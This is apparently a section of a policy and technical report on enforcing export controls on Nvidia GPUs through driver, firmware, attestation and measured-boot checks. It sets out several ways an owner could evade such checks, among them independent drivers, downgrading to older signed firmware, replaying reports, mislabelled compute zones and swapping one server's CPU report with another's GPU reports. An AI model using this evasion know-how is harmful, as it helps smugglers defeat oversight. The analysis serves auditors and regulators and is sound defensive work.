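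The developer of nvdriver, a reverse-engineered replacement for Nvidia's driver, left out the restrictions that Nvidia had put in its own. For example, Gerke reports in *NVIDIA-Treiber per Reverse Engineering nachgebaut* that nvdriver should allow P2P transfers between GeForce cards. An owner who switched to nvdriver would also remove a governance check in Nvidia's driver, without having to find it in the code.

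Nvdriver still needs Nvidia's firmware, which users have to get by downloading Nvidia's software, according to Tom's Hardware's *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features*. For Turing and later cards, the installation script puts the GSP firmware in the right place. For older cards, back to Maxwell, it unpacks the firmware they need, as Root.cz's *Ovladač nvdriver 0.2 dostal instalační skript a podporu řady RTX 4000* explains. Nouveau was held back on some of those older generations because it lacked files it could distribute.

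Hartford used AI to write much of the code, and it reached this point quickly. Nova has been in development for far longer and cannot yet run CUDA, though its developers are also designing new interfaces and have to satisfy the Linux kernel's reviewers. An owner who wants to remove a check does not have to do either. If AI tools continue to make this kind of work easier, keeping a kernel driver's source code secret will protect a check even less than it does now.

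The following table lists what each project replaces and what it keeps:

| Project | What it replaces | Signed Nvidia firmware it still relies on | Use for AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouveau | Kernel driver | Separate files on the later Maxwell chips, Pascal and Volta; GSP-RM on Hopper and Blackwell; either on Turing and Ampere | No CUDA; some Vulkan programs through NVK |
| NVK | User-mode Vulkan driver | Whatever the kernel driver underneath loads | Programs with a Vulkan version |
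| Nova | Kernel driver | GSP-RM and the signed programs that start it | None yet |
| Tinygrad's direct mode | CUDA library | Whatever Nvidia's kernel driver loads, including GSP-RM on recent GPUs | Programs written for tinygrad |
| LibreCUDA | CUDA library | Whatever Nvidia's kernel driver loads, including GSP-RM on recent GPUs | Can start compiled CUDA programs |
| Nvdriver | Kernel driver | GSP-RM on Turing and later; extracted firmware on older cards | Unmodified CUDA programs, tested mainly on the V100 |

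### Compilers and translation layers

A compiler turns the code a person writes into instructions for a particular chip. Several projects replace Nvidia's compiler or translate CUDA programs for other hardware. These projects do much less than independent drivers to help an owner evade a check on an Nvidia GPU, though press coverage often groups the two together.

ZLUDA runs programs already compiled for CUDA on other companies' GPUs, chiefly AMD's. It replaces Nvidia's CUDA library and translates the program's instructions as the program loads. SCALE, from the British company Spectral Compute, compiles CUDA source code for AMD GPUs. Neither disables anything on an H100, but both would help a company avoid Nvidia's checks by buying AMD chips, which is one reason for a regulator to apply the same rules to both manufacturers.

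Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a language and compiler for writing the small programs that do most of the arithmetic in AI models. It can compile programs for Nvidia and AMD GPUs. On an Nvidia GPU, it replaces Nvidia's compiler for the CUDA language and sometimes Nvidia's mathematical libraries. The compiled program normally still goes through Nvidia's user-mode driver, kernel driver and GSP-RM, so Triton avoids a check only if the check is in the Nvidia compiler or libraries it replaces.

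Nvidia's licence for its CUDA development kit forbids users to reverse-engineer the kit's output in order to translate it for a non-Nvidia platform. This clause seems to be aimed at tools like ZLUDA, which start from compiled programs. It fits SCALE less well, because SCALE starts from source code that the customer usually wrote. The clause does not cover somebody who replaces a driver on Nvidia's own GPUs, though other terms might. The licence is also unlikely to deter a company that has already smuggled H100s.

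### What an owner would give up

The best performance figures for an independent driver are Hartford's own. On a V100, nvdriver raised memory bandwidth by 26.8%, from 822 to 1,042 GB per second, and Gerke also reports that a language model processed its prompt 12.3% faster. These gains came mainly from running the memory at 1,107 MHz instead of Nvidia's 877.5 MHz. At equal memory speeds, nvdriver and Nvidia's driver delivered about the same bandwidth. Hartford turned the higher speed off by default after some users had stability problems.

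Equal bandwidth is the more important result for governance. The kernel driver mostly sets up the work and does little while it runs, so a competent replacement should not slow a long training run by much. But these results come from one developer's tests on a 2017 GPU that has no GSP. Users have reported successful CUDA tests on an RTX 4090 and crashes on other cards. The project lists Hopper and Blackwell as targets, but Cybernews found that testing beyond the Volta generation was limited.

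An owner gives up more by using the other projects. With tinygrad's direct mode, he has to run his models in tinygrad, and with NVK, he has to find or write Vulkan versions of his software. A daily.dev summary of Phoronix's coverage of 2025 says that machine learning through Vulkan was approaching CUDA's speed, but it gives no figures. NVK's developers were also still making basic improvements to its compiler. Phoronix's *Mesa 26.0 NVK Driver Lands Improvement For NVIDIA GeForce RTX 20* describes one, a correction to the compiler's figure for how much work a Turing GPU can handle at once.

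Nobody has published a comparison on a cluster of H100s, where small losses in communication between GPUs can add up. For now, the owner of such a cluster has little reason to try any of these projects. Nvidia publishes the source code of its kernel driver, so he can delete a check from it and keep everything else. The independent drivers become useful if Nvidia stops publishing the code.

### Whether a GPU can compute without GSP-RM

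If a GPU cannot compute without GSP-RM, a check in GSP-RM should still work after all of these replacements. Nvidia's driver, nouveau, Nova and nvdriver would all send the GPU the same signed file, so the check would run with any of them. The evidence that GPUs cannot compute without GSP-RM differs between generations.

The condition fails on Turing and Ampere GPUs, which Nouveau can run without GSP-RM, although not at full speed. An A100 owner would do better to turn the GSP off in Nvidia's proprietary driver, probably with little loss of performance.

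On Hopper, Nouveau and Nova both depend on GSP-RM, but it is unclear whether Nvidia's proprietary driver can run an H100 with the GSP off. If it can, an owner does not need an independent driver to avoid GSP-RM.

The evidence that a driver needs the GSP is strongest for Blackwell, where Nvidia's own driver, Nouveau and Nova all need it. But independent developers chose GSP-RM partly because it saves them a lot of work, and they have not ruled out every alternative. Phoronix's *The New Rust-Written NVIDIA "NOVA" Driver Submitted Ahead Of Linux 6.15* describes the firmware as doing much of the hard work. To avoid GSP-RM on Blackwell, a team would have to find other signed firmware that could start the GPU's engines, then write its own code to manage them. If Nvidia has never signed such firmware for Blackwell, the team would need a flaw in the signature checks.

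Independent drivers also make it easier to keep an old GSP-RM, because the owner no longer needs the Nvidia driver from the same release. An independent developer can choose one firmware version and keep improving the driver without changing the firmware. In June 2026, Hubbard (2026), in *[PATCH v12 05/22] gpu* still used definitions for version 570.144, although Nvidia had already released drivers from its 590 series. If Nvidia added a location check to a later version, an owner could stay on 570.144 and still get new driver features, unless the chip enforced a minimum version.

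The check would also have to cover channels that are already open. An owner who writes his own kernel driver can open channels while his permission is valid, keep them open and submit every later job through them. GSP-RM would have to close those channels, or stop the GPU altogether, when the permission expired.

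## How the GPU reports its firmware state to a remote verifier

An owner who keeps running an old version of GSP-RM can make his server display a newer version number, because he controls the software that displays it. To verify the firmware, an outsider needs a report signed by the GPU, which Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can produce through attestation. This report is strong evidence of which firmware the GPU loaded, but outdated firmware can still pass verification, and the report does not cover the driver on the host.

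### One attestation from start to finish

A program called the verifier judges the GPU's report. It can run on an auditor's computer, on the owner's server or in Nvidia's cloud. It has no direct line to the GPU, so the driver relays its requests using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), the industry standard by which a device proves its identity and reports measurements. Gu and colleagues traced an attestation on an H100:

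1. The verifier picks a random number, called a nonce.
2. It collects five certificates that connect the GPU's attestation key to Nvidia, and asks Nvidia's revocation service whether they are still good.
3. The driver passes the nonce to the GPU in a request for measurements.
4. The GPU returns a report with the nonce, 64 measurement records, and data identifying its driver and VBIOS versions. The attestation key signs the whole report.
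5. The verifier tests the signature and makes sure the nonce is the one it picked.
6. It downloads two Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), Nvidia's signed lists of expected measurements. One is for the driver version named in the report and the other for the VBIOS version. It tests their signatures and certificates too.
7. It compares the GPU's records with the expected values. Any mismatch means that attestation fails.

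Each record contains the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings.

The nonce stops the owner from reusing an old report. Without it, he could save a good report in Kuala Lumpur, ship the GPU to Shenzhen and send the saved copy whenever somebody asked. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* for its Python tools requires a 32-byte nonce, which is long enough that a random one is very unlikely to repeat. But the nonce doesn't protect against reuse if the owner's software chooses it, because he can then collect a year's worth of reports before the GPU leaves Malaysia.

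The GPU stores the last two certificates in the chain, one for its permanent identity key and one for its attestation key. The driver supplies the other three, including Nvidia's root certificate, on which trust in the rest depends. The root certificate is self-signed, so an owner could make one and have an altered driver supply a whole forged chain. The verifier prevents this by discarding the driver's copy of the root and using one it already has.

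The revocation service uses OCSP (Online Certificate Status Protocol), a standard way to check whether a certificate's issuer has withdrawn it. According to Nvidia's *Releases* page, the service has covered H100 devices and their manifests since July 2023. If Nvidia revoked the certificate of a GPU known to be in Shenzhen, that GPU would fail every later attestation but would keep computing.

Verification produces a list of separate findings. The current version of Nvidia's *GPU Claims* includes whether the nonce matched, whether secure boot was on, whether debugging was off, and which driver and VBIOS versions the GPU reported. When Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) verifies the GPU's report, it signs the findings, so the owner can deliver them to an auditor but can't change them. A verifier on the owner's server gives an auditor much less assurance, since the owner can edit the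 program to report a pass.

### How the attestation key depends on the firmware

The GPU signs its reports with a second key rather than its permanent identity key. It calculates the second key from a secret in its fuses and measurements of its firmware.

A toy example shows how the attestation key depends on the firmware. Suppose the secret is 37 and the genuine firmware's fingerprint is 12. The GPU multiplies them to get 444 and keeps the last two digits, so the attestation key is 44. An altered copy of the firmware has the fingerprint 13, which gives 481 and a key of 81. The altered firmware never receives the key 44 and can't calculate it without the secret. A real design needs a one-way function instead of multiplication, so that firmware can't use its key to calculate the secret.

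The permanent identity key then signs a certificate for whichever attestation key results. The certificate also contains a firmware identifier, which the verifier compares with the report. An owner who managed to run altered firmware would therefore have a different attestation key, and the certificate would identify the altered firmware.

Gu and colleagues write only that "specific firmware measurements" are used to derive the key. If those measurements cover GSP-FMC, the first replaceable program on the GSP, but not GSP-RM, then replacing GSP-RM doesn't change the key. The verifier would then rely on GSP-FMC to record GSP-RM's hash correctly. That is reasonable as long as GSP-FMC is genuine and has no exploitable flaw, but a regulator should ask Nvidia which programs the key covers.

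This design can also limit the damage from a stolen key, as AMD's version-dependent keys do. An owner who used a flaw in one Nvidia release to extract the attestation key could sign false reports with it. But if the flawed program was part of the mix, the certificate would still identify the flawed firmware, and a verifier could refuse it. Theft of the permanent identity key would be much worse, because whoever had it could certify any attestation key, and Nvidia could only revoke that GPU's certificate after somebody noticed.

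Changing the key does not help against an attack on firmware that is already running. Suppose the owner loads a genuine GSP-RM and then exploits a bug in it to switch off a location check. The GPU recorded the hash before the attack, so the report still shows an approved version. Nvidia's *Introduction* to its RIM service lists "Runtime / Dynamic States" among the GPU's measurements, and some attacks might change them. The list does not define these states, so an auditor can't assume they would reveal this attack.

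### Unsigned, outdated and withdrawn firmware

Suppose again that Nvidia adds a location check to GSP-RM in its March driver release, and the owner wants to run firmware without the check. He can try an edited copy of the March firmware or go back to the genuine February release. The outcome of going back depends on what Nvidia has done with the February manifest.

| Firmware | Does the GPU run it? | Status of its manifest | Result with Nvidia's default settings |
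|---|---|---|---|
| Edited March release | No | Nvidia never made one | No report |
| February release | Yes, unless the chip enforces a higher minimum version | Good | Pass |
| February release | Yes, with the same exception | On hold | Fail |
| February release | Yes, with the same exception | Revoked | Fail |

Secure boot normally stops the edited copy, so attestation becomes useful when the owner finds a flaw that gets the copy past the signature check. If the flaw leaves the measuring code intact, the GPU records the hash of the edited file, and the verifier rejects the report because no value in the March manifest matches. If the flaw also gives the owner control of the measuring code, he can record any hash he wants. Only the derived key could then expose him, and only if the attack changed one of the measurements used to derive it.

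The February release passes every step without the owner forging anything. The GPU correctly reports the February version, so the verifier downloads the February manifest, and all the values match. Nvidia publishes a separate manifest for each version. A sample RIM service reply, posted on a wiki page of the IETF, the internet standards body, lists one for the H100's 535.104.05 driver, which came out well before the 550 series. This shows that Nvidia doesn't simply remove a manifest when a newer driver comes out, though the old manifest's certificate may no longer be valid.

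To catch the downgrade, the auditor has to add a rule that rejects the February version. Nvidia's software supports such rules, but the sample in Nvidia's *Configuring attestation* tests only whether each device is a GPU and whether its measurements match. The measurement test also seems to pass when the measurements don't match, because the comparison result is the text "success" or "fail" and the policy language treats any text as true. The software may reject a mismatch before it reaches the rule, but anyone who copies the sample should test for "success" explicitly.

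The results give versions as text, and a version rule that compares them alphabetically would accept 550.90.07 as newer than 550.127.05, because 9 comes after 1. Even a correct numerical comparison isn't enough when Nvidia maintains several series. If Nvidia added the location check to the 580 series and to a late release of the 550 series, every 575 driver would have a higher number than the protected 550 release but no check. A list of approved versions, or a minimum for each series, avoids this problem.

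Nvidia can also make old firmware fail verification for everybody by revoking the certificate on its manifest. By default, Nvidia's verifier requires the revocation service to return the status "good", according to the *Evidence Policy*. The troubleshooting guide for the Python tools describes a driver or VBIOS with a revoked manifest as "no longer usable" and tells the user to switch versions, although the GPU will still run the firmware.

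Nvidia puts a certificate on hold to mark software as early-access. The verifier rejects the certificate by default, but a customer who wants to test an early release can set the verifier to accept it, and the result then carries a warning. A regulator should normally refuse firmware whose certificate is on hold, though the hold is not evidence that anyone has found a fault in the firmware.

Manifests can also expire. In Nvidia's sample results, the driver manifest's certificate expires in February 2027, while the GPU's attestation certificate lasts until the end of 9999. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users with an expired manifest to move to a newer version. Expiry therefore gradually limits the use of old firmware, unless Nvidia renews the certificate.

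Revocation is an imprecise tool for governance because it also affects honest customers worldwide who still use the February release. An auditor who keeps his own list of approved versions doesn't need Nvidia to revoke anything.

The auditor also needs a fresh answer about revocation. Nvidia's verifier puts a random number in each request to the revocation service so that nobody can substitute an earlier answer. Customers can turn this off to use saved answers, which is faster, but Nvidia warns that this allows replay attacks and recommends an encrypted connection as partial protection. Nvidia also offers a local service, Trust Outpost, which stores manifests and revocation answers for sites with no internet connection. An owner who controls that stored copy may be able to keep using an answer from before the February release was revoked.

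### What the GPU does after a failed attestation

In confidential computing mode, the GPU accepts no work until somebody marks it as ready. According to Nvidia's introduction to its attestation software, the user or the system managing the machines has to set this state explicitly, so the verifier doesn't control it. An owner with administrator rights inside the protected virtual machine can presumably set it after attestation fails, or without running attestation at all.

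That is enough for a cloud customer, who can withhold data after a failure, but it doesn't restrain an owner who wants to use the GPU anyway. The security company CENSUS tested H100s on Google's cloud in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) and found that the attestation report doesn't reflect the ready state either, so an auditor can't use it to learn whether the owner has started using the GPU.

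Nvidia's software can also attest GPUs outside confidential computing mode, which helps because most owners do not need that mode. The ready state does not apply to these GPUs.

### What the "driver" measurements cover

Because of the two manifests' names, an auditor who learns that a GPU has passed the check against the driver manifest could easily mistake this for proof that Nvidia's driver is running unaltered on the server.

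In the Nvidia forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user investigating attestation on Hopper GPUs explains that he also expected the driver manifest to contain hashes of Nvidia's kernel modules. He then compiled and loaded a modified kernel module, and the comparison with the manifest still succeeded.

A reply in the thread explained that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver delivers to the GPU at startup. The GPU signs those measurements together with ones for the VBIOS and the fuses, and the driver only passes the result on. The reply confirmed that Nvidia's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly".

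This was one user's test of one modification, and the thread doesn't describe what he changed. But the explanation fits Nvidia's list of measured components, which includes "Driver UCodes", described as code that the GPU loads and executes. It also fits the limits of secure boot, which cannot identify the program that sent the firmware either.

The driver version in the report is therefore best read as the version of GSP-RM and the other firmware that came with it. An owner who runs an independent driver with the signed firmware from release 570.144 would probably get a report listing 570.144, even with none of Nvidia's kernel driver on the machine. If Nvidia put a location check in the kernel driver, the owner could delete the check and still pass verification.

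The user concluded that something on the server's main processor would have to measure the kernel driver. That separate system has its own root of trust, and the GPU's signature adds no assurance to its measurements.

### The evidence behind Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, uses the same procedure for its daily or on-demand integrity tests, with NRAS as the verifier. The result appears on the machine's status page, next to health information. The tests still do not cover Hopper GPUs, although Nvidia's attestation services have supported the H100 for more than three years.

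Nvidia's post on the general release claims that the tests ensure every GPU has a known-good configuration that is "untampered with and up to date". "Untampered with" fairly describes what attestation can show about firmware, but "up to date" would need a version rule like the ones described above, because old firmware matches the manifest for its own version. The post doesn't mention such a rule, so an auditor should ask to see the versions in the signed NRAS result as well as the pass or fail. The machine's detail page also displays a driver version, but the guide describes it as information that the agent collects on the server, along with the kernel and operating system versions.

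The post also describes the manifests as products of VBIOS builds, whereas the RIM service's documentation refers to both driver and VBIOS builds. This may just be loose wording. But if Fleet Intelligence compared only the VBIOS, an owner could go back to an old GSP-RM without affecting the result, so this is worth checking with Nvidia.

Neither the post nor the user guide specifies who picks the nonce. For an audit, NRAS or the auditor should pick it. The timing of the tests also matters, because an owner who knew that a test ran at three every morning could restart the GPU with approved firmware shortly beforehand and switch back afterwards. Requests at unpredictable times, with a short deadline for the answer, would make this disruptive, because every firmware change interrupts the GPU's work.

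The signed evidence does not appear to include the GPU's location. Nvidia's list of measured components covers hardware settings, firmware and device states, but neither it nor the detailed list of results includes location. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the operator puts a machine on the map by assigning it to a compute zone, which may stand for a data centre, a state or a country. A newly enrolled machine's zone is "Unassigned" until then. An operator in Shenzhen could put a machine in a zone called Kuala Lumpur, and the GPU could still pass its integrity test.

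Before the release, an Nvidia official described a different method that estimates location from communication delays, but the user guide doesn't mention it. If Nvidia has added such an estimate, the software calculating it is outside the GPU, and its result would need separate protection. Nvidia's services record the IP address of anyone who requests an attestation, according to the privacy notice in Nvidia's *Introduction* to NRAS. The address gives a rough location, but an owner can hide this by sending the request through a server in another country.

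A designer could tie location to the signed report by having a landmark server choose the nonce and time the reply. But each millisecond spent signing adds as much as 150 km to the GPU's maximum possible distance from the server. If the GPU took a tenth of a second to produce a full report, that maximum would grow by 15,000 km and exclude very little of the world. A location check probably needs a quick signature on a short message, with the full firmware report sent separately under the same identity.

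An auditor reviewing past results should not depend on the owner's account. The user guide gives a default retention period of 365 days, but customers can change it and can also mute alerts for a whole fleet. These options are sensible for a maintenance tool, but for an audit, Nvidia or the regulator would have to keep a separate copy of the results.

### Genuine GPUs that fail attestation

Some Hopper GPUs have failed attestation because Nvidia repaired their memory. Before a customer returns a faulty GPU, Nvidia's diagnostic program can permanently disable a bad memory channel by burning fuses, which can make a replacement unnecessary. The GPU measures those fuses. According to an Nvidia advisory, older drivers' reference values didn't account for the change, so a repaired GPU fails with a measurement mismatch, the same error that altered firmware would cause. The advisory lists five affected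 driver versions between 550.54.14 and 550.113, and Nvidia fixed the problem in 550.127.05.

Nvidia tells customers to install the newer driver and, until then, to show the advisory to their security teams. This is good advice for a customer who trusts himself, but an auditor should be more careful, because the owner of any Hopper GPU that fails verification on one of the five drivers can cite the advisory as the explanation. Installing the new driver doesn't show whether that explanation is true, because it also replaces the GSP-RM the owner was running. If the GPU then passes, its memory may have been repaired, or the owner may have removed altered firmware between the two checks.

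The auditor would do better to save Monday's report and find out which of the 64 records differed. The first version of NRAS's results listed the mismatched records with their expected and actual values, but Nvidia's documentation doesn't list those fields for versions 2.0 and 3.0. The signed report still contains the GPU's values, so the auditor can compare them with the expected values himself. He also needs to know which records cover the fuses, but Nvidia's list of measured components doesn't give the record numbers for each category.

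The troubleshooting guides mention other innocent causes. A GPU fails verification if it is in developer mode or if Nvidia published no manifest for its driver or VBIOS. A broken network connection can also stop the verifier from getting the manifests. Both guides suggest trying again, changing the driver version or resetting the device before concluding that something is seriously wrong.

Even rare false alarms would be a problem for an export-control scheme that covers many GPUs. If one GPU in a thousand had repaired memory and an affected driver, daily tests of 100,000 GPUs would produce 100 false failures a day. Inspectors could not visit every site, and an owner who was tampering could hide among the others. The Chip Security Act's reporting rule would allow extra time before anyone has to report a failure, and cases like the memory repair are a good reason for it.

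### Who can verify the reference values

The forum user who had modified his kernel module also asked whether he could reproduce the "driver" measurements without getting them from a GPU. The reply didn't address that question, which matters because a match between the GPU's records and the manifest is evidence that the GPU loaded what Nvidia expected, but an outsider can't use it to verify independently that the expected values belong to a particular program, or that the program contains a working location check.

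CENSUS researchers found that the main attestation procedures worked as expected, but they criticised "opaque firmware trust anchors that cannot be independently verified" in the combination of Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs they tested. They could verify part of the server's own software by building a system image from a public version of Ubuntu and correctly predicting one of the measurements before starting the machine. Nobody has publicly reported doing the same for the GPU's 64 records. Gu and colleagues also complain that Nvidia has published no detailed specification.

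Changing the verifier doesn't remove the dependence on Nvidia. Intel runs a competing attestation service, but its design for servers with both companies' chips still uses Nvidia's service, NRAS, to check the GPU against Nvidia's manifests. An auditor can run Nvidia's open-source verifier on his own computer and inspect every comparison it makes, but the expected values and revocation answers still come from Nvidia.

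A laboratory could test whether the manifest describes the firmware that ordinary customers receive without having Nvidia's source code. It could buy an H100 through a normal channel, install a driver release from Nvidia's website, record the 64 values and compare them with the manifest. To find out what the firmware does, the laboratory would need the source code of GSP-RM and a way to build the release from it and obtain the same hash.

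## Verifying the host driver and the server's firmware

A GPU's attestation report covers the GPU's firmware but not the kernel driver or the monitoring agent on the server. If a governance check runs in one of those programs, the auditor needs separate evidence that the owner hasn't altered it. Measured boot and confidential virtual machines can each provide some evidence, but secure boot in the operating system provides very little.

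### Secure boot on the host

Host secure boot is a chain of signature checks, much like the one inside the GPU. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the server's motherboard stores a set of certificates, which manufacturers often preload from operating-system companies such as Microsoft, Red Hat and Canonical. The startup firmware uses them to verify the bootloader and halts if the check fails. The kernel must pass a similar check before it verifies the drivers. If a driver fails, the system may disable it and continue booting.

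This protects an owner from an intruder who tries to install a different driver. It gives a regulator little protection because, as with the patched Linux drivers, the owner can turn it off or make the server accept their own signing key.

An outsider wouldn't notice either change, because secure boot produces no signed report. An agent on the server can report that secure boot is on, but the owner can edit the agent.

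### Measured boot with a TPM

Measured boot records a hash of each program in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the server's board, before the program starts. An outsider can later use this record to find out what ran, but measured boot does not stop any program from running.

Software can't write a value of its choice into the TPM's registers. It can only extend a register, which mixes a new hash into the existing value:

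new value = H(old value, hash of the next program)

H is a hash function, and the register returns to its starting value only when the machine restarts.

A toy version multiplies the old value by 7, adds the program's fingerprint and keeps the last two digits. Suppose the bootloader's fingerprint is 12, the kernel's is 30 and the driver's is 45. Starting from 0, the register goes to 12, then 14, then 43. If the owner edits the driver and its fingerprint becomes 46, the register ends at 44. The edited driver can't prevent this, because the TPM recorded its fingerprint before it ran. In the toy version, the driver could then extend the register with 35 to get back to 43, but with a real hash function nobody knows how to find such a number.

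To read the record, an auditor sends a nonce, and the TPM signs it together with the register values. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) explain that the signing key derives from an endorsement key, which the manufacturer puts in each TPM. A certificate for the endorsement key lets the auditor confirm that the TPM is genuine. The owner has neither private key, so he can't sign a false record. If he turns the TPM off, the auditor gets no signed answer.

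This helps only if the auditor requires a fresh answer and rejects any value that isn't on an approved list. Such a list also makes secure boot more useful, because the TPM also records whether secure boot was on and which certificates the server accepted.

The basic record stops too early to cover Nvidia's driver, which is usually a separate file that the kernel loads later. CENSUS recommends two Linux features that can cover it. IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture) hashes files as the system loads them and can add the hashes to the TPM. The other, dm-verity, protects a whole read-only disk partition with a single hash. If that hash is among the boot settings that the TPM records, changing any file on the partition either changes the record or makes the file unreadable. The monitoring agent could be on the same partition as the driver.

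The record also covers only what the server loaded, so an owner with administrator rights could start an approved system and then alter the driver in memory. To prevent this, the approved system would have to deny the owner those rights, which is a major restriction to place on someone who owns the machine.

The first measurement is another weak point, because the server's startup firmware usually makes it. If the owner replaces that firmware, the replacement can send the TPM the hashes of approved programs while it starts different ones. Intel's Trusted Execution Technology reduces this risk by having the processor enforce a separate measured launch of the hypervisor.

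### Confidential virtual machines

AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's equivalent, TDX (Trust Domain Extensions), create confidential virtual machines, whose memory the server's administrator can't read. The processor also measures the virtual machine's initial contents, and a remote party can request a signed report of those measurements. The owner can still start any virtual machine, but a modified one produces different measurements.

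TDX keeps one measurement of the virtual machine's startup firmware and has four more registers that software can extend, like those of a TPM. Rezabek and colleagues use the first three for the firmware's settings, the kernel and its startup files, and applications, and reserve the fourth. AMD's SEV-SNP has a single measurement, fixed at launch, so the driver must be either included in that measurement or stored on a disk that the measured software verifies.

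A virtual TPM could record later programs on either system. But if the hypervisor provides the virtual TPM, the owner, who controls the hypervisor, can falsify the record. Newer designs avoid this by running the virtual TPM inside the confidential machine.

Manifold Labs, a cloud company, already uses confidential machines against the owners of servers. It rents out GPUs that belong to anonymous providers, so it has to treat each provider as a possible attacker. Patidar, Bindra and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs*, describe how a virtual machine starts:

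1. Manifold copies a standard Ubuntu disk image with Nvidia's driver already installed and encrypts the copy with a new random key.
2. It calculates the measurements that the firmware, kernel and startup files should produce, and stores them with the disk key on a key server.
3. The provider downloads the image and starts it. A small program in the startup files requests a TDX report and sends it to the key server.
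4. If Intel's attestation service accepts the report and the measurements match, the key server releases the disk key. Otherwise the disk stays encrypted.

The startup measurements cover the program that unlocks the encrypted disk. They don't include the driver's hash because the driver is on that disk, but the provider never receives the key needed to edit it.

The provider can ignore all this and run the same GPUs with his own driver, but he would lose Manifold's customers, because Manifold sends no work to a machine that fails attestation. A smuggler who wants to train his own models doesn't need those customers, so a regulator would have to withhold something else he values.

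The signing keys for TDX reports trace back to Intel. CENSUS points out that Intel could sign an altered report and still produce a valid certificate chain, though CENSUS considers this unlikely. A regulator would therefore have to trust Intel as well as Nvidia.

Owners can also attack the hardware. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) watched memory traffic with equipment that cost less than $1,000 and extracted an Intel attestation key from a fully updated server, which let them forge TDX reports. Intel and AMD both treat this attack as out of scope.

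| Method | What it covers | Who controls the keys | Can the owner switch it off unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot with signed drivers | Signatures on the bootloader, kernel and drivers | The owner decides which certificates the server accepts | Yes |
| Measured boot with a TPM | Firmware, bootloader and kernel; the driver too, with IMA or dm-verity | The TPM holds the signing key, and its maker or another issuer certifies it | No, if a remote party demands fresh reports |
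| Confidential virtual machine | Startup firmware and kernel; the driver too, if the image is built for it | The processor's attestation system signs, and Intel or AMD certifies the key | No, on the same condition |

### Joining the CPU and GPU reports

An auditor who relies on a check in the driver has to establish that the approved driver controls the GPUs. That requires evidence from both the server's processor and the GPUs.

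Intel (2026) offers a combined attestation through its Trust Authority service. A program in the confidential machine collects a TDX report from the processor and a separate report for each GPU from Nvidia's driver. Intel verifies the TDX report, normally forwards the GPU reports to Nvidia's service, and puts both sets of results in one signed token. A request can cover up to eight GPUs, and the token contains an identity number for each, which an auditor could compare with an inventory.

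The auditor still has to read the whole token, not just the GPU result. In Intel's sample, the overall result for the GPUs is a pass, but the TDX section gives the server's security status as "OutOfDate" and lists six security advisories.

A bigger problem is that the two kinds of report can come from different machines. Suppose an owner has two servers. Server A runs the approved virtual machine with Nvidia's unaltered driver. Server B runs an edited driver on the GPUs he wants to use freely. He submits A's TDX report together with B's GPU reports. All the reports are genuine, so the token appears to show that B's GPUs are running under the approved driver.

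Intel allows the GPU to be "local or remote" and describes no check that the TDX report and the GPU's report come from the same machine. After forging a TDX report, Chuang and colleagues exploited this weakness to pass off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own.

Manifold's remedy is to put the GPU reports inside the TDX report. The TDX report has a field that the virtual machine can fill with its own data before signing, and Manifold's software uses it for the GPU attestation and details of the server. The field holds only 64 bytes, so it presumably contains a hash of them.

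Intel's combined service didn't work on Google's cloud when CENSUS ran its tests, so CENSUS linked the TDX report and the GPU result in another way. Its software put the hash of a web certificate in the TDX report, then sent the GPU result over a connection protected by that certificate.

Both links depend on the software in the virtual machine, because TDX signs whatever data that software supplies. An owner who runs his own virtual machine can put server B's GPU report in server A's TDX report. The auditor therefore has to confirm that the virtual machine's measurements are on the approved list before relying on either link.

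A correct pairing can still change after the report. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker can detach a GPU and assign it to a different virtual machine. Manifold repeats the combined attestation about every 72 minutes, with a new nonce each time.

Rezabek and colleagues propose tying the confidential machine to the TPM of the server it runs on. A certificate for that TPM would show which cloud company operates the server. They assume that a cloud company would not tamper with its own servers, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh anything it could gain. That assumption is reasonable when a bank's customer wants to know where the bank's software runs, but under export controls the cloud company may be the suspect.

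A regulator could instead record the identities of each server's processor, TPM and GPUs during an inspection, and later accept only reports from the same combination. This would expose the simple swap between servers A and B, but it would not catch an owner who had extracted the registered processor's key.

### The management controller

Administrators can also reach a GPU through the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), which has its own memory and network connection. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a technician who logs in to the BMC can control the server's power, replace its startup firmware and update the firmware of its GPUs. These actions don't have to go through the operating system, so a check on the kernel and driver could miss them.

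The GPU still rejects edited firmware that arrives through the BMC, but an owner could install an older signed version this way if the GPU accepts one. He could also use the BMC to replace the startup firmware that makes the first TPM measurement. He normally has the BMC's password, and the Supermicro flaws show that the BMC's own firmware may be open to tampering too.

In confidential computing mode, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block every path from the BMC to a customer's data and let it read only anonymous information about the card's health. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't specify whether the mode also blocks firmware updates. This may not matter much to a regulator, because an owner can turn the mode off, install the firmware they want and turn the mode back on.

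Some Nvidia systems can attest the BMC's firmware. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* describes how this works in the switch trays of the GB200 NVL, a Blackwell system. A security chip next to the BMC measures the BMC's firmware image and signs the result with its own key. Similar chips cover the switches and the startup firmware of the tray's processor. The BMC collects the signed reports and passes them to the verifier over the management network. It could withhold a report, but it doesn't have the keys to forge one.

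A TPM separately covers the bootloaders and some of the startup settings, and a verifier can't get the TPM's reports through the BMC. This division is useful because another chip measures the startup firmware, and its report would show the change if the owner replaced that firmware to send the TPM false hashes.

These details apply to the trays that connect GPUs to each other. A regulator would need the same evidence for the trays that contain the GPUs, and should supply the nonce for every request. If a request made through the tray's command interface has no nonce, the BMC chooses one, which could let an owner who controls the BMC reuse an old report.

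### Keeping a list of approved software

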